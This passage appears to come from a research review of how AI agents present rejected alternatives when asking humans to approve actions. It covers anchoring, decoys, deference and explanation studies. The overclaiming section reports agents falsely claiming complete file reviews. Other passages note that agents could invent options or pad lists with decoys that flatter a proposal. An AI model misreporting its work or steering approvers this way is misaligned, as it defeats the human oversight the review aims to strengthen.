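Few participants in the experiment suggested specific alternatives by themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or model. Ten more said they would change the variables or the model but didn't say how. One of those ten said they were too rusty to come up with suitable methods. This supports showing alternatives to people who are reviewing work outside their expertise, but a system administrator who reads a delete command can probably think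 of other ways to free space. The participants might also have named more alternatives if the researchers had asked for them directly.

Applying these results to approvals is harder. The researchers chose the single analysis because it was extreme, to see whether people anchored on it. An agent will presumably propose something nearer the middle most of the time, and then a list that includes the extremes might draw people away from a good answer. The experiment cannot show how often that would happen, because no participant saw the median result alone. The value calculation includes this risk as m, the probability of a mistaken switch, and a fairly small increase in m could cancel the benefit.

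The display also presented all the analyses as equals, whereas an agent asking for approval recommends one option and says it rejected the rest. Two participants said they would have liked to know which analysis the AI preferred. Human experts had designed all nine analyses, so the study did not test whether an agent can produce a good set of alternatives. Participants reported beliefs about monkeys and marriages but did not have to approve anything, and no analysis counted as wrong, so the results can't show whether alternatives help people tell good proposals from bad ones.

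### Asking approvers to imagine a change

If people rarely think of alternatives, an agent could ask them to instead of supplying a list. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Each person saw five plans and the drafts based on them. Three plans had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps.

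Participants looked over the work and rated how ready it was. One group then answered a what-if question by picking the most critical step of the plan and considering how the result would change if that step were altered or failed. A second group picked a step and identified what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A third group did both exercises, and the rest just clicked to proceed. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

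Overreliance, meaning acceptance of a flawed plan or draft, was highest in the what-if group and lowest in the group that looked for assumptions. This was the only significant difference in overreliance, and the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. Neither group's rate differed reliably from the rate with no question, so the study does not establish that imagining a change increased overreliance.

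Ghosh and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate a rate for each group across all five tasks, adjusting for differences between the tasks and the participants:

| What participants did before the final rating | People | Estimated share of wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Identified hidden assumptions | 45 | 33% |
| Identified assumptions, then answered the what-if question | 59 | 42% |
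| Clicked to proceed | 60 | 52% |
| Answered the what-if question | 50 | 58% |

The paper labels these percentages as accuracy, but they are almost certainly error rates, because their order is the exact reverse of the accuracy results in the main text and the discussion treats the lowest figure as the best. They combine overreliance on the three flawed plans with underreliance on the two sound ones, so they don't measure overreliance alone. The paper reports two tests of the gap between 33% and 52%, and the gap is statistically significant in only one.

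The group that looked for assumptions also had the lowest rate of underreliance, though the differences on that measure could be chance. If the pattern is real, it suggests that the question about assumptions helped people tell good AI output from bad and didn't just make them stricter.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether the questions helped. According to the paper's summary, users found the what-if question more helpful, but the ratings of the two questions did not differ significantly. People who answered both gave the highest ratings, but they did not make significantly fewer mistakes than people who answered neither. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried each question, six preferred looking for assumptions and four preferred the what-if question.

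A likely weakness of the what-if question is that a person can answer it well without doubting the plan. Someone might correctly reason that the report would be a mess without the step that groups the reviews by theme, but that is an argument for the plan. Several interviewees did treat the question as a check on whether the plan's logic was sound, and paid less attention to what would happen under a different plan.

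The two questions also gave participants different amounts of help. The what-if question used the same template for every plan, and participants had to think of the change themselves. For the assumptions question, a language model had written several assumptions the AI might have made at each step, and participants could choose among them. The better results with this question may be due as much to those suggestions as to the kind of thinking it called for.

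For rejected alternatives, this distinction matters more than the ranking of the two questions. The results are a reason to be sceptical of asking approvers to imagine alternatives, but they provide little evidence about the effect of showing them alternatives, because nobody in the study saw another plan.

### Considering the opposite

Older psychological experiments explain why showing people another possibility might help. People evaluating a claim tend to look for reasons it might be true and neglect what would follow if it were false. In *Considering the Opposite*, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies with conflicting results on whether it deters murder. People normally rate the study that agrees with them as better conducted and end up holding their original view more strongly.

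Telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little to correct this bias. Another group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study's methods the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction, and this largely removed the bias. In two experiments, on capital punishment and on impressions of someone's personality, the researchers prompted people to consider the opposite either by direct instruction or through materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both worked better than telling people to be fair.

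The second approach resembles a list of rejected alternatives, in that the display itself brings the other possibility to mind. In the first approach, people are asked to test their own judgement against the contrary result. This differs from the what-if question that Ghosh and colleagues used, because someone can predict the consequences of changing one step without considering whether the plan is any good.

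Explaining how an event might turn out a particular way tends to make that outcome seem more likely. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that also explaining a second outcome reduced this effect, even when the second wasn't the opposite of the first, apparently because it led people to think of still more possibilities. It helped much less when people found the second outcome implausible.

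An approver deciding whether to delete a backup therefore might not need to see the case for leaving the disk alone. Seeing that the agent rejected compressing the logs could be enough to make them ask what else is possible, but seeing that it rejected buying a new server probably would not be. An agent that pads its list with weak or invented options would lose this benefit.

This is an inference, because participants in both sets of experiments had to work through the other possibility themselves, while an approver can glance at "compress log files" and move on. Listing alternatives saves approvers from having to come up with them, but it doesn't ensure that they take them seriously. Asking approvers to imagine an alternative requires more thought from them and may produce nothing useful.

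A display might get some of both benefits by stating when each alternative would be the better choice, for example "compress the logs if anyone might still need this backup". That line names an option and shows that the deletion assumes nobody still needs the backup. An approver who remembers the auditor's call would see at once why that assumption matters. None of these experiments tested such a display.

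### Plans outside the request

An agent can only list options it has considered, and it may never consider the best one if the user's request rules it out. A traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 might accept a lower rating if the meals cost less than half as much. They may not know this until they see the prices, but an agent that treats 3.8 as a strict minimum will not show them the cheaper restaurants.

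Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, examined how well agents discover such plans. They built 88 travel tasks and 87 shopping tasks, each with a worthwhile trade-off that the request excluded. Each simulated user had a hidden scoring rule that determined which plans they would accept, and a language model turned the verdicts into ordinary replies. Because the researchers planted a trade-off in every task, the study can't show how often real requests exclude something better.

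Before planning began, an agent could revise the request after asking the simulated user questions or showing plans, using up to ten units of feedback. A separate planner then searched for a plan that met the revised request. The planner delivered an acceptable plan in 12% of the travel tasks when given the original request, and in 55% when the researchers wrote the hidden trade-off into the request.

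To compare ways of getting there, Zhang and colleagues restricted two models to one kind of interaction at a time:

| How the agent revised the travel request | Acceptable plans, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Acceptable plans, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Without consulting the user | 19% | 19% |
| By asking about preferences | 22% | 14% |
| By showing pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 26% | 32% |
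| By showing one excluded plan at a time | 35% | 39% |

Showing plans from outside the request clearly beat asking questions, and most of the gain came within the first four units of feedback. That is encouraging for a display with room for only two or three alternatives. But when the same models could choose how to interact, the planner delivered acceptable plans about as often or more often, 31–36% of the time for Gemini and 43–47% for Claude. Across all the agents given that choice, only about a tenth of actions involved showing the user a plan. An agent limited to one method should show plans, but the study doesn't establish that agents would do better overall by showing more of them.

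Simulated users judge every plan consistently, but real approvers may not. As a check, the researchers asked 20 students to choose between a plan that met a traveller's request and one that broke it. In half of the cases, the plan that broke the request made up for it with something the traveller valued. In the rest, it offered something the traveller did not care about. The students chose the plan that broke the request 70% of the time when the trade-off was worthwhile and 18% when it was not.

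Treating the first figure as a hit rate and the second as a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 1.4, so the students could tell good alternatives from poor ones fairly well. But they had considerable help from a written profile of what the traveller did and did not value, and from a one-line summary of how the request had changed. Approvers judging for themselves may know their own priorities better, but they won't have them written down beside the options.

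Finding the right alternative may be the harder part. Even when Zhang and colleagues told Gemini to look for trade-offs and test them on the user, it ended up with a meaningful one in only 28 of the 88 travel tasks, or 32%. Planning a trip differs from freeing space on a server, but the figure is a useful check on the assumption that the agent lists the better option 80% of the time. At 32%, the gain in the server example falls from 7.0 minutes to 2.8, and showing the list takes a minute more than it saves.

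## How the proposed option anchors the comparison

Anchoring is the tendency to keep judgments too close to the first option or figure seen. An approver usually sees the agent's proposal first and the alternatives afterward, as options the agent rejected. Anchoring could lead approvers to treat the proposal as the standard and examine the alternatives only briefly, even when one of them is better.

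The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, demonstrated the effect with numbers in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Some British and American adults said whether more or fewer than 100 babies are born in the US each day, while others answered the same question with 50,000 in place of 100. Everyone then estimated the actual number, which is about 9,900. Both groups knew that the figure they saw was random. Among people without AI help, seeing the larger figure still raised the median estimate by about 24,000.

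An approval screen can pull people towards the agent's proposal in three ways. If the agent proposes deleting a backup, approvers who read that option first may judge the alternatives against it. The screen also marks deletion as the agent's choice, so approvers could favour it even if it were listed last. Seeing three options may also stop them from thinking of a fourth, such as moving the backup to cheaper storage.

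Shuffling the options would remove the effect of order, and unmarking the recommended option would remove the effect of the recommendation, but neither change would help an approver who never considers options outside the list.

An experimenter could separate order from recommendation by showing everyone the same options and varying both. Suppose that these shares of approvers chose deletion:

| | Deletion listed first | Deletion listed last |
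|---|---|---|
| Marked as the agent's choice | 70% | 60% |
| Not marked | 45% | 35% |

In this invented case, listing an option first adds 10 points and marking it adds 25. To measure how much the list limits people's choices, the experimenter could compare how many people suggest a fourth option unprompted with how many choose it when the screen shows it.

If the agent is usually right, its recommendation is evidence and approvers should lean towards it, so not all of the 25 points would be a mistake. The effect is an error only where it is larger than that evidence justifies.

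The existing experiments mostly change several of these things at once.

### The AI's two likeliest answers

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a setup close to showing a proposal with one rejected alternative. They collected 1,886 questions on science, general facts, long texts and deceptive AI behaviour. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence.

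The researchers then picked the questions the model was least confident about. They showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and asked for their own answer. The results cover 122 questions, each answered by three people. In the table, "right" and "wrong" refer to the answer the model gave most often.

| Share of answers that were correct | No help | Two AI answers shown |
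|---|---|---|
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| The 46 questions the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| The 76 questions the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All questions, by majority vote | 35.2% | 38.5% |

The AI alone got 37.7% right, and people with help only just matched that. The 17.4-point gain where the AI was right is statistically significant, but the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of overreliance.

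That conclusion is plausible, but the difference of about 12 points between the two gains is weak evidence for it. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance too. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers also did no worse than people without help.

People gave one of the AI's suggested answers 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, people who took a suggestion were correct 22% of the time, compared with 28.9% for those who gave another answer.

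People who took a suggestion could be correct only because the two answers sometimes included the right one, even though the model usually answered incorrectly. A second answer can therefore make up for a wrong first one, but it can also mislead. On the questions the AI got right, people took one of its answers 77% of the time but were correct only 60.9% of the time, so at least 16% of responses must have used the wrong suggestion.

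Xu and colleagues also report that people tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. This would matter a great deal for rejected alternatives, but the evidence is weak. They found the pattern by reading questions on which most people had missed a correct suggestion, and it appeared in two sets of questions that contributed only seven cases in total.

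If people sensibly favour the answer the model puts first, most of their mistakes will be in cases where the second answer was right. Showing that order itself matters would have required swapping the answers for some participants.

The larger limitation is that the comparison group had no help at all. People who saw two answers also received two explanations, so the gain could have come from either answer or from the explanations. Isolating the effect of the alternative would require another group that saw only the first answer.

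Only 46 people saw the two answers, and none were recruited as experts in the subjects. All the suggestions came from one model. The gain shrinks to 3.3 points when answers are combined by majority vote, which suggests that the model mostly helped individuals reach answers that a group would have reached anyway.

Seventeen of the questions asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, the task closest to an approver's job. The published percentages imply that people gave 26 correct answers out of 51 without help and 35 out of 51 with it. The improvement is encouraging, but the AI alone got 14 of the 17 right, so people would have done better by adopting its usual answer.

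Suggestions seemed to help most when they made an answer easier to check, for instance by pointing readers to the relevant part of a long text. People sometimes used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut on tedious problems. An approver can quickly check how much space compressing the logs would save, but finding out whether anyone still needs the backup may take several phone calls, so people are likely to skip that check.

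### An alternative worse than a wrong recommendation

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) compared showing one option with showing two. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, such as a retired woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right on about 71% of the questions, while unaided people were right on about 30%.

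One group saw the AI's suggestion and the reasons for it. A second group saw the suggestion alongside an exercise that "many people" would choose, with an explanation of only the differences between the two. The researchers predicted this other exercise from other people's earlier answers. For a third group, the other exercise was random. A fourth group chose an exercise first, and the explanation then compared the AI's suggestion with their choice.

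| What participants saw | Followed wrong suggestions | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| The suggestion and its reasons | 58% | 39% |
| The suggestion compared with a likely human choice | 58% | 47% |
| The suggestion compared with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| The suggestion compared with their own first answer | 59% | 43% |

Comparing the suggestion with a likely human choice improved people's own skill. They scored 8 points higher afterwards than people who had seen the suggestion alone, a statistically significant difference. While using the AI, the two groups were about equally accurate (56% with the comparison, 58% without). The skill test took place in the same session, so the gain may not last. If it does, approvers who see comparisons might gradually get better at judging proposals, even if the comparison does not improve the decision at hand.

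Overreliance did not fall, largely because of the study's design. To make the AI err, Buçinca and colleagues had it suggest the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose. The alternative was the next most likely wrong choice. The explanation therefore compared two wrong exercises, although the correct one was still on the menu of seven.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people compared two poor options and chose the better one. An approver could do the same with a list that omits the best plan. In the earlier calculation of a list's value, the probability that the agent lists the better option would then be zero, so the list could only waste time or cause mistakes.

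The experiment therefore provides fair evidence about bad lists but almost none about good ones. Bad lists may be common, though, since the travel-planning agents that Zhang and colleagues studied usually missed the worthwhile trade-off.

Some people would have made these common mistakes without the AI, but it misled others. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with AI help were correct 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

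People who saw two options before deciding reported feeling freer in their choices than people who saw only the suggestion, but they followed wrong suggestions about as often. Approvers could therefore tell a developer that a list of options left them in control while still accepting the same bad proposals.

### When a weak option flatters its neighbour

An alternative can also change how good the proposal looks. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this attraction effect in 1982. Adding a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than another, can make people more likely to choose the option that is clearly better than the decoy.

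Suppose that an agent proposes deleting the backup and an approver compares the options on two measures:

| Option | Space freed | Time to recover from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the backup | 100 GB | 19 hours |
| Compress the logs | 40 GB | 1 hour |
| Delete the photo archive | 80 GB | 24 hours |

Choosing between the backup and the logs is hard because it means trading space against risk. Deleting the backup is clearly better than deleting the photo archive, because it frees more space and takes less time to reverse. Deleting the archive is not so clearly worse than compression, because it frees twice as much space.

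If 50 of 100 approvers choose to delete the backup when they see only the first two options, and 60 choose it when the archive is also shown, the decoy has led ten more people to choose deletion without giving them any new information about the backup or the logs.

An agent could produce such a list without intending to mislead. When it looks for ways to free space, it may consider several similar deletions, propose the best and report the others as rejected. The list would then be full of options that make the proposal look good. Listing a poor version of compression, such as a slower method that saves less space, would instead make compression look better and might draw approvers away from a sound proposal.

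The effect may not appear. The trial by BIT offered people an online magazine subscription for $59 or a print and online subscription for $125. Half of them also saw a print-only subscription for $125, which is worse than getting both for the same price. Among people without AI help, this decoy did not increase the share who chose the combined subscription, but the share who chose the online-only one fell by about 10 percentage points, apparently because some people picked the decoy.

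Another group had to consult an AI adviser, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, before answering. In that group, adding the decoy cut the share choosing the cheap subscription by about 30 percentage points, three times the drop in the previous group.

When BIT's researchers tried the adviser themselves, it sometimes identified the decoy, explained that it pushes people towards the combined subscription, and then recommended that subscription anyway as the logical choice on a direct comparison. Without the decoy, it sometimes dismissed the expensive subscription as a pricing trick and steered people to the cheap one.

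Yet the same kind of advice almost removed the anchoring effect in the question about births. Among people who consulted the AI, seeing 50,000 instead of 100 raised the median estimate by only about 2,000. This is probably because the AI could supply the number of births, whereas the best subscription depends on what the reader wants. Choosing how to free space on a server depends on both facts and preferences, since an agent can look up how large the backup is but not how much its user would mind losing it.

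These results need some caution because 30% of the people who had to consult the AI dropped out, compared with 6% of those without it. BIT calculates that some of the differences could shrink substantially or reverse under worst-case assumptions about who left. The AI was also an outside adviser commenting on a fixed list. If an agent compiles its own list, a decoy might influence the agent's choice before the approver sees anything.

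In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people followed wrong suggestions 58% of the time, whether or not they also saw the likely human choice. Seeing that alternative therefore didn't make them more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. This is only a rough test of whether a poor alternative has that effect, because the likely human choice wasn't always worse than the suggestion in every respect, as a true decoy would be.

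### Options without a recommendation

If marking the agent's preferred option pulls approvers towards it, a designer could remove the mark. Tim Miller (2023) proposed a general version of this idea, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* The system filters out unlikely options or suggests new ones, and the person decides which to examine. The system then gives evidence for and against each of those options, without necessarily recommending one.

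Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Their model calculated how strongly each feature of a house, such as its age or location, supported each price band:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this band) / P(feature | the other bands)]

A feature has a weight of 0 if it is equally common in a band and in the others, a positive weight if it supports the band, and a negative weight if it counts against it. One group saw the model's choice and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence, but not which band it referred to. A third group saw the evidence for all three bands, but not the model's choice.

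The model was wrong on 6 of the 12 houses. The last two columns apply the earlier formulas to the average rates, counting agreement with the model as approval.

| What participants saw | Agreed when the model was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its choice and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| The evidence, but not the choice | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.1 | −0.2 |
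| Evidence for all three bands, but not the choice | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.6 | −0.4 |

People who saw evidence for every band were better at telling the model's good answers from its bad ones and less inclined to agree with it overall. They took no longer than people who saw a recommendation.

This is one of the more encouraging results for showing alternatives. The improvement probably came from seeing the evidence for the other bands. Hiding the recommendation may not have caused it, because the group that saw evidence for one unnamed band also had no recommendation, and its discrimination was the worst of the three. A fourth group that saw evidence for all the bands with the model's choice marked would have settled this. That group would also have been the closest to an agent that shows its rejected alternatives.

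Readers can also often work out the model's choice from the display when it is hidden, because with equal numbers of houses in each band, as here, the model chooses the band whose weights have the highest total. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured the wrong band, and everyone in a follow-up study who saw the full display and explained their choices picked that band. An agent that writes the case for each option could influence approvers just as effectively without saying which option it prefers.

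*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. 375 people in Germany estimated how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such estimates as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the correct answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

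| What participants saw | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| The AI's estimate | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| The estimate and the evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only if they clicked for it | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The version in the last row is closest to Miller's proposal and had the worst average. The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance, since each person made only four estimates. The differences in time are more reliable. The evidence added roughly 10 to 16 seconds per estimate.

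Two of the groups differed only in whether they saw the AI's estimate beside the evidence. Their scores were 0.201 with the estimate and 0.185 without it, a gap too small to show that seeing it did any harm. Only 63% of the people who had to click to see the evidence did so in every round, so approvers who have to request alternatives may often not read them.

The task also had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. The house-price task had three, which may be one reason the fuller display helped there.

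### Two opposing cases

Fregosi's *How to Explain in XAI?* describes a related method, the Judicial protocol. The system presents competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument that may be wrong, and the clinician decides between them like a judge hearing two sides.

In a first test, 16 spine surgeons and radiologists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays. They diagnosed each image unaided, then saw two highlighted versions, one supporting a fracture and one supporting no fracture, and could change their answer. Their accuracy was no worse afterwards, and experienced clinicians improved. *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) notes that less experienced users benefited less, possibly because two arguments were too much to process.

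This test compared the clinicians with their own unaided judgement, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a second look at the X-ray. The study also cannot show whether two opposing cases work better than a single recommendation, because no clinician was shown a recommendation on its own. Fregosi designed a further experiment to make that comparison, with a single system that is right 80% of the time, and predicted that the single recommendation would produce more accurate diagnoses.

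The difference between novices and experts matters when people review an agent's proposals. A system administrator might use two competing arguments to test what they already know about the server, but someone who asked an agent for help because they did not understand servers would have little basis for choosing between the arguments.

### What approvers lose when the preference is hidden

An agent's preference summarizes everything it found out, including details that do not fit on the screen. Suppose the agent compares three options, and the one it prefers is best 80% of the time, while each of the other two is best 10% of the time. Suppose also that an approver working alone would pick the best option 60% of the time, and that each of the two options they passed over would be best 20% of the time.

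If the approver leans towards compression and the agent prefers deletion, and they make their mistakes independently, the weights are:

- deletion: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- compression: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- buying storage: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

Deletion therefore has a 67% chance of being the best option, and compression has a 25% chance. An approver who can see the agent's preference should switch from compression to deletion. Without that information, they would choose compression and be wrong in three out of four such cases.

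Suppose the AI is usually right, and only 50 of 1,000 proposals are bad. At the rates in the house-price results, showing evidence for every option without a recommendation would stop about 10 more bad proposals than showing a recommendation with its evidence, but it would also lose about 63 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad proposal does more than about six times as much harm as a good one does good, which is probably true of deleting a backup but not of most routine commands.

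These rates come from a task where the model was wrong half the time, and people might trust a more reliable agent more.

The agent's preference can also be a sign that it has misunderstood the task, as when it proposes deleting the only copy of some data even though compressing the logs would free enough space. An approver who sees three unmarked options might pick compression without noticing the problem, and the agent would carry the same misunderstanding into its next step.

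Shuffling the options while still marking the agent's recommendation would avoid these losses. Marking the recommendation and giving evidence for every option would too. Both approaches let the approver see all the information the agent has offered. They are better first choices than hiding the agent's preference, although none of these experiments tested either one on an agent's proposals.

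## How reasons for rejecting an option produce deference

An agent that lists a rejected alternative often gives a reason, such as "I considered compressing the logs, but that would free too little space". An approver can use the reason to check the agent's choice, but the reason can also encourage deference, which means accepting a proposal because the agent seems competent, without assessing it.

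Deference and anchoring can lead to the same mistaken approval. An anchored approver compares deletion with compression but starts from deletion and adjusts too little, while a deferring approver skips the comparison. Anchoring doesn't require trust in the source, since even a number people knew was random shifted their estimates of US births toward it. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could show all approvers the same screen but tell half of them that the agent has a poor record. If that half approves about as often as the rest, anchoring is the likelier explanation, but if it approves far less often, people were probably relying on the agent's competence.

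Deferring to an agent that is usually right can be sensible, but an approver who accepts everything stops no bad proposals, so asking for approval only adds delay.

### An argument or a sign of effort

The note about compression can win approval in two ways. If true, it is a good argument, because an option that frees too little space doesn't solve the problem. It also suggests that the agent considered more than its first idea, which may reassure someone who can't judge the argument.

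Varying the quality of the reason would separate the two. Suppose that approvers see the same proposal to delete a backup, with one of three notes:

| What the agent writes about compression | Approve the deletion |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I rejected it because the logs are plain text" | 75% |
| "I rejected it because it would free too little space" | 80% |

Plain text compresses well, so the reason in the middle row doesn't support deletion. In this invented case, 15 of the 20 points would come from the appearance of effort and 5 from the argument. The experimenter could also present the agent's next proposal without reasons and check whether people who saw the earlier note approve it more readily than people who didn't. That would mean the note had raised their opinion of the agent as well as of the one deletion.

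Trusting signs of effort is reasonable if they are reliable, but agents often report work they haven't done. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review sets of files, then checked the logs to see whether each agent had seen at least one line of every file. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent had not. In 409 of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap.

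The other 366 runs covered every file. Even if the agent claimed a complete review in all of them, only 366 of 775 such claims, or 47%, would have been true. The claim was some evidence of a complete review, since only 32% of all reviews were complete, but it was more likely to be false than true. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

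The rates come from long file reviews in five scenarios, so they may not carry over to short lists of alternatives. But a false claim such as "I considered compression" is even easier to write than a false account of a review, and it is harder to check because considering an option may leave no trace in the log.

### Reasons for an answer and reasons against it

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how explanations affect people who can't easily check an answer. Participants with a high-school education saw eight hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from the AI model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. They said whether each answer was right and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

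The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates while working towards an answer), a summary of the trace, an explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

The paper gives the share of answers that people judged correct and the share of those that were wrong. Multiplying these and dividing by the share of all answers in the study that were wrong (0.5) gives the rate at which people accepted wrong answers. That rate was 47% (0.573 × 0.409 / 0.5) when people saw arguments for and against the answer, and 58% (0.660 × 0.439 / 0.5) when they saw only arguments for it. The table also shows the acceptance rates for right answers, discrimination (d′) and the approval threshold (c).

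| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Arguments for it | 74% | 58% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw the two-sided display. Compared with showing the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The summary raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided display improved people's ability to tell right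 answers from wrong ones.

The two-sided display differed from the full trace in the threshold for accepting an answer. People who saw both sides accepted fewer answers, whether right or wrong, which helps when mistakes do a lot of harm. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are bad. At these rates, approvers who saw both sides would stop about 6 more bad proposals than approvers who saw only arguments in favour, but would also reject about 60 more good ones. The two-sided display is then better only if a bad proposal does more than about 11 times as much harm as a good one does good. Deleting a backup would meet this condition, since a bad deletion loses 19 hours and a good one gains one.

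These figures are imprecise because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. The 11-point gap between 47% and 58% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Of the five displays, the one showing arguments in favour is most like an agent explaining only why it rejected other options. Showing these arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. If people had responded only to how thorough the explanation looked, the two increases should have been about equal. The difference may mean that people took in some of the content, but it could also be chance.

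*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is earlier and less encouraging. Palod and colleagues summarise it as finding that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Groups of 25 are too small to overturn that result, so until a larger study finds otherwise, developers should expect an agent's reasons to raise approval of bad proposals as well as good ones.

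The arguments against an answer may have done little to help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones because some of them were generic. For one correct solution, the listed objections were that someone might misapply a rule, forget a factor of one half or get a sign wrong, but none identified a mistake. Doubts like these apply to almost any answer, just as "this might delete something important" applies to almost any deletion. For a decision about deleting a backup, the date when someone last opened it would be more useful.

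People were more likely to accept an answer, and less likely to judge it correctly, when they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached it. They accepted 87% of these answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said the trace had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. This looks like deference, but people rated the traces after deciding, so some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

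Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem are the best comparison for an approver who can't work out the right choice themselves. They judged 59% of answers correctly with the full trace, 57% with arguments for and against, 51% with only arguments in favour, and 47% with the answer alone. Guessing would give 50%, so participants who saw only arguments in favour were about as accurate as if they had guessed.

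### Missing steps are the hardest to see

An approver who reads the reasons may still miss their flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and description of a social situation, along with an AI system's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail.

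| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

If reports of errors in sound reasoning are counted as false alarms, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.7 for missing steps and about 1.5 for the other two faults. When people missed an error of any kind, their agreement and trust stayed close to the levels for sound reasoning.

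Park and colleagues also examined ordinary explanations from six AI models and found that omissions were the most common fault, affecting roughly 56–68% of the explanations. A list of rejected alternatives that leaves out the best option has a similar omission. Approvers may therefore be worst at noticing the fault that matters most, though participants in this study checked moral arguments, not lists of options.

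People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error (correlation −0.29). This may reflect deference, in which people who like a conclusion don't examine the reasoning behind it. It may also be that finding an error lowered their agreement, since participants answered the question about errors first. The researchers acknowledge that the data don't show that agreement reduces attention.

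The effect of tone is clearer, because the researchers varied it at random. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording ("might", "perhaps"), 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording ("clearly", "without doubt"). Agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include the sound explanations, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general, rather than worse at telling flawed explanations from sound ones. Either way, an agent that writes "compression is clearly inadequate" will probably face fewer questions than one that writes "compression may be inadequate".

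Telling reviewers which faults to look for could help, at least when the reviewer is an AI. When the researchers asked an AI reviewer a general question about errors, it caught 31% of the missing steps. When they gave it a list of error types, it caught 79%. It wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations in both cases. With a prompt specifically about omissions, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations, which would be a serious drawback when most proposals are good.

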